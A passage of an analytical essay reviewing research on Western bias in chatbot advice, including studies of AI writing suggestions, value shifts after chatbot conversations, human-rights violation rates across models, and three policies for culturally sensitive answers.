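The work of telling a model which culture to answer for falls on the people whom its default answers suit least. The Canadian AI company Cohere (2026) describes users who have to explain meticulously how their situation differs from the one a model assumes. A user in Amsterdam usually doesn't have to do this. Tao and colleagues also expect users outside the English-speaking and Protestant European countries to check the answers for bias themselves. But users must first suspect that an answer is skewed, and an answer that presents Western norms as universal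 gives them little reason to.

Companies could add the user's country to the chatbot's hidden instructions. This would reach people who have never heard of cultural prompting, but it would also apply the national average to everyone, including migrants, minorities and the woman who wants to live alone. It might also make answers worse in places like Finland, if newer models still behave as GPT-4o did.

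A chatbot could also ask a short question about where the user lives or what their family expects. This would take a few seconds and be needed only when the answer depends on that information. GPT-4o often declined to guess a likely name or city when it wasn't told the country, which counted as a failure in a multiple-choice test but would be a reasonable start to a conversation.

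## Would less Western answers be better answers?

The case for developers making chatbot answers less Western is that people all over the world ask chatbots for advice, and the answers tend to present one tradition as neutral, which misleads users or crowds out other knowledge.

Hardly anyone disputes that people everywhere use chatbots. Studies of default answers support the claim that chatbots favor a Western perspective, though the evidence is stronger for moral advice than for opinions on climate. But studying the answers can't show how they affect people. The case for less Western answers also depends on the premise that they would be better for the person who asked.

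### The argument from epistemic justice

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, and Khanna and Li apply two forms of it to language models. In testimonial injustice, people believe a speaker less because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. A model does something similar when it ranks contributions lower or mistranslates them because they are in a less dominant language. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks shared concepts for making sense of its experience. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) reviews a stronger charge, "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI erodes ways of understanding that people already had. On this account, a chatbot's "view from nowhere" makes non-Western thought look inferior.

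McKenna and Tshuma make the argument from South Africa, using Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's distinction between academic and epistemic freedom. Academic freedom lets scholars express their ideas, while epistemic freedom lets them theorise from where they live, without European assumptions. Ndlovu-Gatsheni objects that African scholars have long supplied raw data while Europe and North America produced the theories. McKenna and Tshuma think chatbots repeat this division. A student who asks how African countries can develop gets a competent answer but does not learn that Africans have their own theories about development.

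The four chatbots they tested also wrote 96 stories about people with mostly South African names. Characters with Black African names typically struggled against poverty with the help of their family's sacrifices, while those with Afrikaans names had plans, such as the timetable in which ChatGPT's Schalk joins an engineering society in February. The researchers give examples rather than counts, so it is unclear how consistent the pattern was. They draw on Ubuntu, a philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. In their view, the stories present African family life from an individualist standpoint, as a burden or a charming custom.

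This objection makes "less Western" a confusing target. Advice to Nigerians would score better on the measure in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* if it gave more weight to family duty. McKenna and Tshuma might see the same change as another portrait of Africans as people defined by duty. They want African scholarship to be visible and students to ask whose knowledge an answer relies on, but they don't ask chatbots to match public opinion.

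### What happens to people who use the suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 Indians and Americans write short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, as well as a request to their boss for leave. GPT-4o gave 65 of the participants autocomplete suggestions. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

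The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is identical. They moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The statistical tests treat 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

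Some of the change was in the content. One participant without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi at Diwali, while one with suggestions wrote about lights, sweets and "joyous celebrations". It is unclear whether people's choices changed. Indian participants picked an Indian public figure in 13 of 24 essays without AI and 16 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

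A similar effect can push Americans away from American habits. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote to a boss in their own language, once unaided, once with a direct AI draft and once with an indirect, apologetic one. The direct draft reduced the Japanese writers' use of apologies, polite requests and similar markers by 3.7 per 100 words, and the indirect draft increased the Americans' use of them by 4.9. Drafts in the style of the writer's own culture had little effect.

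Much of this result follows from the design. The researchers had picked drafts that contrasted as much as possible, and on average 87 to 95 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the emails kept the draft's style. The experiment does show that people send such drafts with few changes, even to a boss, but it didn't measure what they believed.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, did measure values. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. Those who chatted then gave more weight to personal goals, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points larger than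 in the other group, on a six-point scale. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

The direction of the shift matches the individualist lean of chatbot advice, but the effect didn't last. All the participants lived in the United States, so the experiment can't show whether Nigerians or Indians would shift the same way.

A cultural match between user and model can also help. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared creative work done with ChatGPT and with Baidu's ErnieBot. A match made solutions to local problems more useful, though not more novel, and did not improve solutions to global problems. A field study based on reports from supervisors and their subordinates gave the same results. Tan and colleagues attribute the benefit to flow, a state of absorption in a task. Since the benefit appeared only in local tasks,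 it may instead have arisen because the matching model knew more about the place. That would be a reason to give chatbots more local knowledge, but not necessarily local values.

The larger harms remain predictions. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how reliance on AI might lead to "cultural collapse", but it uses simulated agents, so its results depend on the simulation's assumptions. It is plausible that a farmer who reads a chatbot's advice gives up a local technique, or that users come to see their own family's values as abnormal, but none of these experiments tested either. The effects researchers have measured are mostly on wording, or fade within minutes.

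### Do less Western models violate human rights more often?

Matching each answer to the average opinion in the user's country would be the simplest remedy, but Zhou and colleagues warn that it could make chatbots more discriminatory. They gave World Values Survey (WVS) questions to five models and ranked countries by how closely their respondents' answers matched each model's. They then compared the results with the countries' rankings on each of the five WEIRD traits.

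The comparison uses Kendall's tau, the share of all pairs of countries that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. GPT-3.5's tau of 0.42 for democracy means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put 71 percent of pairs in the same order.

For the human-rights test, three judge models checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges flagged it as breaking an article.

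| Model | Tau, Western | Tau, democratic | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

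Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, Qwen and BLOOM, were "2% to 4% more likely" to give answers that violate human rights. One of BLOOM's answers, for example, agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

The difference of 2 to 4 percentage points holds only when compared with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and a higher rate than BLOOM under all three regional charters. Its answers also supported the statement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The comparison covers only five models, so GPT-4's low rate could reflect its greater ability or safety training rather than its values.

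The judging is also too imprecise for such small differences. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged the answers and were also three of the models tested. They matched the human verdict on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers. But if about 14 percent of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would be right about 86 percent of the time. Some of the violations are also doubtful. For example, the judges counted the answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running as a violation, although it describes an abuse without approving of it.

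The survey data used in the study are a better argument against matching a chatbot's answers to the majority view in each user's country. In New Zealand, 91 percent of people said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A chatbot that matched the majority view in Tajikistan would tell a woman there whose husband had beaten her that the beating may have been justified.

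### Who wrote the yardstick?

A critic could reply that this test measures Western models by a Western standard. Most of Africa was under colonial rule when the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. Of the UN's 58 members, 48 voted in favour and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union, although Zhou and colleagues say that 58 nations supported it.

The standard reply is that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had authors from many countries. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its main drafters, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta had "all men" changed to "all human beings". *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) argues that a worldwide test of AI needs concepts that different cultures have negotiated, and that the declaration provides these better than technical measures such as toxicity. Principles that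 are unpopular in a country also have supporters there. Almost a quarter of Tajiks, for example, reject wife-beating in all circumstances, and an answer that followed the national average would leave out their view.

The regional charters partly address the critic's objection, since African, Arab and Southeast Asian governments adopted them. They share most of the declaration's principles, though the African charter gives more weight to collective rights. But BLOOM's poor record largely disappears when models are judged against these charters, so the ranking of models depends on which document is used.

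A model can also accept all the rights on the list and still rank them in a Western way. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. This resembles the priorities of the United States, which never ratified the UN treaty on economic, social and cultural rights. But part of the difference is justified, because civil and political rights include the bans on slavery and torture, which allow no exceptions under international law.

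Results from newer models don't suggest that a non-Western chatbot must be worse on rights. Raad and colleagues put 1,124 questions to four chatbots and coded the answers by hand. Of the answers from Fanar, a Qatari model, 10.2 percent conflicted with the declaration, compared with 11.2 percent for ChatGPT, 35.8 percent for Gemini and 42.1 percent for Grok. But another 12.5 percent of Fanar's answers were refusals, filtered or otherwise unusable, and only half were fully in line with the declaration, compared with 73 percent for ChatGPT. Most of the researchers work at the university that developed Fanar, and they didn't measure how Western any of the models' values were.

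### Three policies, two questions

Instead of matching the national majority, a chatbot could give everyone the same answer or set out several traditions. No experiment seems to have compared these three policies, but two cases show the drawbacks of each.

One of the real dilemmas in Rahman and colleagues' study comes from a man of 23 who covers half of his family's rent and is the main carer for a younger sibling, who has a learning disability. He has committed himself to renting a place two hours away, and money is running out at home. Suppose he lives in a country where most people would tell him to stay.

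For the other case, suppose a herder in northern Kenya asks whether the community should let a company plant trees on its grazing land in return for carbon payments.

| Policy | The young carer | The herder |
|---|---|---|
| Match the majority | Stay, because family comes first | Accept, if most Kenyans want more trees |
| One answer for everyone | Move, because your life is your own | Accept, because trees store carbon |
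| Several traditions | Reasons for staying and for leaving | What herders, foresters and carbon buyers each want |

A chatbot that matched the majority view would tell the young man what his relatives are probably telling him already. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) points out that the average also hides differences by age and social position. This harms minorities most. A gay man in a conservative country would get the same disapproval from the chatbot as from his neighbours. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) adds that treating culture as a checklist turns it into static stereotypes, which is already a risk with prompts that name a country.

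A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer doesn't have to guess where the man asking is from. But human rights don't determine whether he should move, so a confident "your life is your own" would present one tradition's ranking of values as universal. That answer would also suit some people in Western countries badly, such as a member of a close-knit religious community in Amsterdam.

Setting out several traditions respects the disagreement, but the answer takes longer to read and may leave him no closer to a decision. The chatbot still has to choose which considerations to mention, and Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that a conversation can shift a user's priorities even when the chatbot recommends nothing. Giving the reasons without assigning them to nationalities would probably help, since he can judge for himself whether his sibling would be safe without him.

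If he were leaving because his father beats him, a balanced list of traditions would be a mistake. His safety should come first in every country, even one where most people excuse the beatings.

For the herder, much depends on facts that are the same whoever asks. If the land is natural grassland, planting trees may damage it. Whether seedlings can survive the dry season and how much water they would take from the wells are also questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on what most Kenyans believe. A chatbot also shouldn't present the human causes of global warming as one tradition's opinion.

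Scientists may not have all the relevant facts, however. The herders may know which wells fail in a drought and where the grass recovers first, even if nobody has published it. Chatbots often leave out Indigenous knowledge, and leaving out facts like these makes an answer less accurate by ordinary scientific standards. A developer can therefore want this knowledge included without believing that truth varies by culture, and can test it like any other claim.

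Even with all the facts, people could still disagree about who should give up dry-season pasture and how to divide the carbon money. An answer that matched national opinion would favor people in towns and farming areas, who outnumber the herders who would lose the land. A universal recommendation to plant trees would leave out that anyone loses. Setting out the competing interests seems the best policy here, as long as the answer is definite about the ecology. The answer could also include questions for the herder to ask the company before anyone signs, such as who may graze the land while the trees grow and who pays if the trees die.
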